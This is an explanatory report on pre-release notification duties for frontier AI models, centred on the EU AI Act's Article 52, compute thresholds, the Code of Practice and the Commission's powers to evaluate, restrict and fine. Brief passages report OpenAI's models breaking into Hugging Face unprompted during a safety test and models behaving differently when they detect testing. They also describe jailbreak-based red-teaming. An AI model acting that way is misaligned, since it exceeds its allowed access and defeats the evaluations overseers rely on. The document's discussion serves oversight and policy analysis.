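# Advance Notification Duties for Frontier AI Models: Telling Regulators Before Release

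## What a notification duty is and what it can lead to

An advance notification duty is a legal duty on a developer to tell a public authority about an AI model, or the training run that will produce it, before releasing the model. Such duties mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The duties are recent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes one that a US executive order imposed in October 2023 and another in the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The US government has since revoked the executive order.

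A notification duty by itself only requires a developer to report. Other provisions determine whether the authority may then read the developer's test results, try out the model, or delay or forbid its release, and laws combine these provisions in very different ways.

### Why an authority would want to know before release

Developers cannot undo some releases, most clearly those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output) anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, point out that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, can take a model down. But nobody can recall the copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot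 make those people install a fix. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

A closed model is easier to correct after release, because outsiders can reach it only over the internet and the developer can patch it or switch it off. But withdrawing it doesn't undo what users did in the meantime, and anyone who obtained working instructions for a pathogen would still have them.

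Testing also takes time, so an authority that first hears of a model on launch day cannot test it before release. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports, from eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. Testing periods have since shrunk. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that developers and testers have published. An AI model researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had three working days with Anthropic's Claude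 Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Many developers publish no access times, so the list may not represent the industry, but these cases show that a few days' warning may allow very little testing.

An authority may also not know that a model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a release to customers produces signals that outsiders can observe, while use inside the company does not. Without a duty to report, the authority learns about a new model when the developer chooses to mention it.

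Early notice also has drawbacks. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a description of an upcoming model would be valuable to a competitor. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts before it has enough evidence may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that passing a risk assessment to a government adds little work, because large training runs are expensive and slow and companies already assess the risks while planning them. That is plausible for a handful of very large companies but much less so for a small laboratory, which is one reason legislators try to write triggers that exclude small laboratories.

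### From plan to public release

Building, testing and releasing a model overlap. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the raw model for use, and developers alternate between adjusting and testing it until the results satisfy them. Staff may be using one version while others still work on the next. Six steps are still worth separating, because a notice at each would contain different information.

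| Step | What happens | What the developer could report |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer settles the design, the data and the computing budget | Expected size of the training run, timetable, intended uses |
| Training | The model learns from data, and the developer then refines it | Computation used so far, test results from saved intermediate versions |
| Internal use | Employees use the model, often for the company's own research and software | Who uses it, for what, and under which safeguards |
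| Testing | The developer and sometimes outsiders look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Results, remaining risks, planned safeguards |
| Limited release | Selected customers or partners get access | Who they are, what has gone wrong so far |
| General release | The public gets access, or downloads the weights | Nothing in advance: the moment for notice has passed |

The internal-use stage in the middle of this table can last for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly six months of internal use for GPT-4 before its launch. Its more recent example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. An early version was available inside the company from February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on April 7. Anthropic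 released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available, so a duty to notify regulators a set time before general release would have had no date to count from.

A developer that notifies the authority at the planning stage can give it months to prepare, but can say very little about what the model will be able to do because the model doesn't exist yet. Just before release, the developer knows far more, but the authority has hardly any time to use the information. A law can address this by requiring notice at more than one stage. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a US approval system, would have the developer describe the planned model before training, including the number of operations the training run will use. It also notes that a developer can save a "checkpoint", an intermediate copy of the model, at any point in training, and that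 evaluators can test that copy.

Some testers doubt that release is still the right point to build rules around. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test, before any release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, arguing that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) will do its damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, the authority needs notice at the stages in the upper rows of the table for it to help much against that danger, though later notice could still help against misuse by the public.

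### Training compute, and why developers know it in advance

A duty that applies before a model exists needs a trigger that someone can check that early. Many laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. The amount above which a law's duties apply is called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 US order used 10^26.

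The total number of operations is easy to confuse with the number per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds). Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take around 53,000 of these chips for one week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, since chips do not always work at full speed. A run of 10^26 needs ten times as many chips, or ten times as long.

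A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. The model's design determines how many operations each piece of training data requires, and multiplying that by the amount of data gives the total. Developers have strong reason to do this anyway, because they have to reserve the chips and pay for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips alone would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at a 2024 rental price that they call optimistic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the European Commission as saying that such training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Once training ends, the developer can calculate the actual total.

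The alternatives to compute thresholds all depend on information that becomes available later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, and risk thresholds, which depend on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute, but measuring them requires a model to test. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for a decision, but the paper considers them too unreliable for that. The number of users is unknown until people start using the model.

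Legislators have two other reasons to use compute as the trigger. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. And companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's design or data. But compute tracks danger only loosely, so Heim and Koessler want it used as a first filter to identify which models deserve a notice and a closer look. Other evidence should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

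Legislators also have to say which computing operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, on the grounds that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more computation and that developers repeat it too often to measure each time. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting everything that improves the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The argument for excluding later work has weakened since 2024 because improvements increasingly come from what developers do after pre-training, according to Bengio and colleagues.

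### What testers look for

These laws often refer to two kinds of test. One, the dangerous-capability test, measures whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, the tester might give the model a set of programs with known flaws and count how many it manages to exploit. In biology, the tester can compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial of this sort, on virology protocols, from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. One group worked with a version of the model without the usual safety filters, another with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third with neither. Testing without the filters helps show what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed.

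In a red-team test, people or automated programs try to get the model to misbehave, often by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording requests so that its safeguards do not catch them. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red teams can adapt as they go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs consistently extract harmful behaviour, such as help with planning crimes, from frontier systems, but that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

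A test that finds no risk is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, especially where testers had little time or access, and that the result depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model can use tools. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on each tester's use, and reach the cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

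### Five things a law can grant

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later must submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need advance approval, as is already required for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Each stage is a separate legal step. Notification laws in general may likewise give an authority any of five things without giving it the rest.

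At a minimum, a notification duty lets the authority learn that a model or training run exists and who is responsible for it. The authority can then arrange for evaluators or ask questions, though the developer may have no duty to answer them.

Requiring documents goes further than requiring notice alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company could disclose about a model in internal use into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Much the same categories would work for a model awaiting release. A law might also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses an acceptably low risk. In either case, the authority is reading the developer's account of its own tests.

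Pre-release access differs from notice in that the authority, or an evaluator it appoints, can use or inspect the model itself. The value of access depends on its terms, which can range from a limited number of queries to a finished product to a month with a version that has no safeguards. miclchen warns that the checkpoint outside testers receive may differ meaningfully from the model the public gets.

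A waiting period is a fixed time after notice during which the developer may not release the model. A filing deadline only sets when the notice is due. If a law requires a developer to notify the authority within ten days of finishing a training run, the developer could finish on Monday, release on Tuesday and file the following week without breaking that rule.

Finally, a law may let an authority block a release or withdraw a model afterwards, though withdrawal helps little once the weights are public. The authority may also be able to allow a release with conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, would let a model without severe risks be released with no extra restrictions. Where some uses are dangerous and others safe, it would attach conditions, such as identity checks on customers or limits on certain uses. It would keep a model off the market where nobody can reduce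 a severe risk with enough confidence. An authority may also hold such powers without using them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance capacity in tiers, has separate criteria for whether approval, licensing or filing rules apply to frontier systems and whether an authority has started to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024.

What an authority gains from any mixture of these is leverage, the ability to change whether, when or how a developer releases a model. Five questions bring out how much a particular law provides:

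1. What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of training compute, a measured capability, the kind of service on offer, or an official's decision about a particular model.
2. When is the notice due, and does the clock start from planning, from the end of training or from release?
3. What must the notice contain? A name and a compute figure call for a different response than a full set of test results.
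4. Does access to the model follow, and if so, does the law guarantee it, or does it depend on a further request or on the developer's consent?
5. What can the authority then do? It may be able to delay the release, attach conditions, forbid it or order a withdrawal, or it may only be able to file the notice.

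## The EU AI Act's two-week notification

Article 51 of the EU AI Act determines which models pose a "systemic risk", and Article 52 requires their developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2025. Notices go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, shows no change to this article.

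### Which models count

The duty applies only to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

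A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that can spread through the many products built on one model. The Commission can also decide on its own to put a model in this category.

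Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may change that threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act (a rule it adopts under powers the law gives it). Until then the threshold stays fixed, but the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the best models. A model can therefore pass 10^25 FLOP and still be well behind the leaders, or it could match them with less compute. Read literally, Article 52 would also require a notice for a model that matches the leaders with less compute, because it has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines mention only two events that currently trigger a notice, which are reaching the compute threshold and making a large modification to a model already in the category. Under them, a very efficient developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP apparently has nothing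 to report unless the Commission acts first.

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version and has to notify if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original used, the cutoff is instead a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission adds detail to the preamble's broad rule on which compute to count. A developer that generates 100 artificial training examples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly available. Compute used for evaluations and failed experiments does not count. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either.

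### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". So the two-week period can start before the model passes the threshold, but the article does not specify how certain the provider has to be.

Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, justifies the early start on the grounds that developers plan their compute in advance. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Recital 112*, early notice also lets the AI Office anticipate releases and lets developers start talking to it early.

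The Commission's guidelines move notification earlier. Providers should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they plan the run and allocate chips before then. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify within two weeks. Under the guidelines, a provider may also have to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which is a lower bar than knowing. A provider whose estimate falls short has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, since later training adds to the total. Monitoring also matters because the estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could end up at 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold.

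The European Commission suggests a simple formula for the estimate: the number of chips, times the seconds of use, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that on average:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate, the run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 2.9 days and 10^26 after about 29 days. If the two weeks started only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, they would end around day 17. By then the developer would have used about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold.

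If the two-week clock starts at planning, a developer that settled the size of the run 60 days before starting it would have to notify at least 46 days before training begins. The gain depends on when the developer makes its estimate, though. The guidelines ask only for an estimate before the run, so a developer that waited until the evening before could argue that it had until day 14 of training, just three days earlier than under the other clock. The words "without delay" count against waiting that long, and a company that had rented 100,000 chips months earlier would struggle to claim that it didn't know what they were for.

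When the two-week period starts matters more for smaller developers. With 10,000 of the same chips, a training run takes about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the period started then, the notice would be due on day 43, about two weeks after the end of a run planned to stop just above the threshold.

The duty began to apply on August 2, 2025. The Commission expected developers that were already training or planning a model in this category to notify it within two weeks of that date. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, so a notice about one of those models may arrive years after its release.

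### Whether a developer is a "provider" before release

The duty raises a legal puzzle because it falls on the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act defines both terms by reference to the market. *Article 52*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the article, includes the definitions. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market". The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Placing on the market means making a model available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it.

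Under a literal reading of the AI Act, a company in the third week of a training run is not yet a provider and does not yet have a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act this way, treating models in research and development as outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model and, under Article 2(8), outside the Act. If that were the whole answer, a developer could launch a model and notify the Commission two weeks later.

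The main argument against this reading is that "will be met" would then cover only a released model that the developer keeps training until it crosses the threshold. The reading also conflicts with recital 112, which gives the AI Office's ability to anticipate releases as a reason for the notice. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), provides a smaller objection. It excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a company that trains a model in order to sell it arguably has another purpose from the start. One could reply that training a product is exactly what "development" means.

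The Commission resolves the puzzle by looking at the developer's intent. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and anyone training or planning a model "with a view to placing" it on the market should give notice. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". This seems the better reading, since the article and its recital make little sense otherwise, but a developer could still contest it in court.

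The two-week rule also leaves gaps. A developer may train a model without having decided whether to offer it in Europe, or may drop its plans for a European launch partway through training. If it later decides to launch there, the two weeks would presumably run from that decision, by which time the model could have been complete for months. A company that never releases the model in the EU could argue that it never became a provider, which would make a fine for a late notice hard to defend.

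Internal deployment is a harder case. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's earlier questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), address developers that build a model into their own AI system and put that system into service. Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses from counting as release, but not for models with systemic risk. A company could therefore put such a model on the market by using it in an internal tool, before the model has any customers.

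However, the Act excludes research and development, and a company whose employees use an unreleased model to write code for the next one can describe that as research. Internal use like that of Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic would raise the question of whether this counts as research if it took place in the EU. The notice may still have been due earlier, at the planning stage, if the company meant to sell the model in Europe.

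### What the notice contains and how a provider can object

The notice can be very short. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. Under the guidelines, a notice for a model that passes the compute threshold should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. The guidelines do not call for a release date, test results or planned safeguards. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reposts a Commission page, directs providers to an e-mail address at the AI Office, which also has practical guidance on notifying.

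A provider that wants to keep its model out of the systemic-risk category has to send much more. Under Article 52(2), it may argue in its notice that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks even though it meets the requirement, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission asks it for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission may therefore learn more about a model whose provider disputes the systemic-risk label than about one whose provider accepts it.

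The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Because the Commission compares it with the best models at the time of the notice, this argument should get easier to make for a model of a given size as the leading models improve. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk the model still poses.

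Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Until the Commission decides, the provider must meet all the category's obligations, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, its decision confirms that the obligations applied from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

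### Designation, reassessment and the list

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk whose provider has not notified it, it may designate the model itself under Article 52(1) and may fine the provider for failing to notify. Obligations then apply from when the model first met the condition, so a provider cannot delay them by not notifying.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model that never triggered the notification duty if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. For a designated model, the obligations start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

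The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 members and first met before enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. The panel matters most for efficient models below the threshold, which the Commission would otherwise learn about only through its own monitoring or through complaints.

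A provider whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment at the earliest six months after the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Developers replace their models so quickly that many could retire a model before a reassessment would help them.

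Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

### What Article 52 leaves out

After a developer has sent its notice, Article 52 does not require it to do anything more before release. The developer does not have to hand over the model or a test version, or wait for a set period. The Commission has no duty to reply unless the developer has contested the classification. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate or restrict a model, and impose fines come from other articles and are discretionary.

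The deadline is also not tied to the release date. In the example with 100,000 chips, a notice at the planning stage would probably reach the AI Office months before release, because training alone takes about a month and testing follows. But a developer that expected to stay below 10^25 FLOP could cross that threshold during late fine-tuning on a Monday, release the model on Wednesday and notify the following week. Its best defence would be that it had notified "without delay" and within two weeks.

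The gap is widest for open-weight models. Recital 112 describes early notice as especially important for models planned for open-source release, because the Act's requirements may be harder to enforce after release. But Article 52 gives the Commission no extra time for these models, so even with early notice it may have to decide quickly whether to use its other powers before the developer publishes the weights.

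The European Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider does to a model after the pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a much-improved version built on the same base would not seem to need a new notice. Developers now get much of their progress from this later work, so a single notice could cover several releases with quite different abilities.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

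Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accept further deadlines. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission said ahead of August 2026 that most of the relevant providers had signed it. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) commits signatories to two main documents.

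The safety and security framework describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The company has to confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If this is the company's first framework, the AI Office should have it at least about a week before release. This is the closest the EU rules come to a waiting period, but it depends on the company's own paperwork, and the AI Office does not have to approve anything. A company that already has a framework may have little to add for a new model.

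The framework does give one useful kind of advance warning. Signatories sort risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates can be date ranges or sets of probabilities. Officials who read them may be able to plan for a dangerous model before the company has settled its design.

The model report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The company has to write the report before release, but only has to give the AI Office access by the time it places the model on the market. The company can delay access by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be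 acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office could thus receive the full test results three weeks after the model's release.

The table continues the example with 100,000 chips. It assumes that the developer settles its plans 60 days before training starts on day 0, has no earlier framework, and releases the model on day 120. The dates are the latest that each deadline allows.

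| Step | Clock starts at planning | Clock starts at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies the Commission | Day −46 | Day 17 |
| Developer confirms its framework | Day −18 | Day 45 |
| AI Office receives the framework | About day −11 | About day 52 |
| AI Office receives the model report | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| AI Office receives the model report after the longest delay | About day 141 | About day 141 |

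If the two-week notification period starts at the planning stage, the AI Office has 63 more days to ask questions, but it receives the detailed evidence about the model on the same day either way.

After release, signatories must update the report if its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new report before offering the changed version and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules partly make up for the lack of a new notice for each version, but the AI Office may again see the report only after the release.

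Providers that do not sign do not have to meet any of these dates. They have to show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### What the public can see

There appears to be no public count of the notifications the European Commission has received, and no sign that it has published the list that Article 52(6) requires. In its explanation of what would change in August 2026, the Commission writes that the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, but it gives no numbers and does not mention a list. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on safety on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that it has not named the recipients.

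Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that at a press briefing on September 11, 2026, the Commission also would not say which model versions are available in the EU when journalists asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

Confidentiality could partly explain why there is no public list of notified models. If developers notify at the planning stage, a complete list would reveal training runs to their competitors. That is a good reason to leave out unreleased models, but it hardly applies to models that anyone in Europe can already use. Without a list or even a total, outsiders cannot check whether developers notify at the planning stage, as the Commission asks, or only once training is well under way.

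## How the European Commission can get access after a notification

A notice under Article 52 does not entitle the AI Office to test the model. The European Commission's powers to do that come from a different part of the AI Act and took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duty to notify. The Commission can use them whether or not a provider has sent a notice.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
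|---|---|---|
| 90 | Act on an alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the provider complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level |
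| 93 | Request fixes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; some measures need an evaluation first |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or through negligence |

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks with providers, and that it may use its formal powers if those talks are not sufficient.

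### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act already obliges it to draw up, and for any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must reply, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make a request if it gives reasons and needs the information for its own work.

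The Commission could make up for how little a notice contains by using Article 91 to request the planned release date and the test results so far. A company that has signed the Code of Practice does not have to share its model report before release, so such a request may be the only way for the Commission to see those results earlier.

The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. The Commission adopted procedural rules in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which let a provider request an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission then weighs whether the delay would harm its investigation. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

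### Evaluations and access to the model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto. If the evaluation is meant to check compliance, Article 92 of the AI Act also requires the AI Office to have first requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient.

That precondition does not apply when the AI Office investigates systemic risks. The AI Act provides for these investigations "in particular following" an alert from the scientific panel, so an alert is a typical reason for an evaluation but not a requirement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the route more narrowly, as open where the panel has issued an alert. The AI Office could start an evaluation directly after a notification, since a provider that notifies without contesting the classification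 has accepted that its model poses systemic risk.

The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but it does not have to.

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to a model and receive answers, or through other technical means, including source code. The July regulation goes much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which would address the usage caps that outside testers have complained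 about.

The regulation forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It does not mention safety filters, but a filter that refuses every question about pathogens would probably count as such a constraint in a test of biological risk. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that record what the testers do, because the provider could otherwise see the test questions and adjust the model to them.

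The provider's main protection is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. For example, a company could reasonably object to handing over its weights for a check on its copyright policy, but would have a much weaker case if the AI Office wanted to know how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list after an open call, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because the organizations with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. However, a contract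 does not automatically disqualify an expert.

A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. Experts must also keep the provider's secrets and maintain security measures. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft rules for giving providers and officials legal certainty.

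In the example with 100,000 chips, a developer that notified at the planning stage, on day −46, and released on day 120 would give the AI Office 166 days. That is enough time to send an information request with a month to reply, consult the Board, decide on access, and then test the model while the developer was still refining it. If the developer notified on day 17, after crossing the threshold, the AI Office would have 103 days, which is tighter but workable. A developer that crossed 10^25 FLOP during late fine-tuning and released two days afterwards would leave no time for any of these steps.

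### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel's alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it has gathered itself, so it can draw attention to a model whose developer has not sent a notice.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes, which may be hard to collect in the last days before a release. Once it has an alert, the Commission may use its powers after informing the Board, but Article 90 does not oblige it to act. The article also does not give the provider a right to reply before the panel votes.

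### Measures against a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures from a provider, which risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. That clause leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can request better safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern".

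The article attaches no such condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to ask for a fix. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher measure, because EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately.

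If the AI Office opens a structured dialogue, the provider can avoid a formal request by committing to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The July regulation adds a faster option, which lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens any proceedings for a fine. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act, so a dangerous model alone would not be enough. The infringement would most likely be a failure to reduce a systemic risk.

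Interim measures are the nearest thing the EU has to a power to stop a release, but their legal basis may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that authorize it to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to block a model when the Act itself does not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. A court may have to decide if the Commission ever uses the power.

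### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% figure applies above a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with no revenue up to €15 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, for ignoring a measure under Article 93, and for refusing access to a model. Failing to send a notice counts as breaking the Act's rules.

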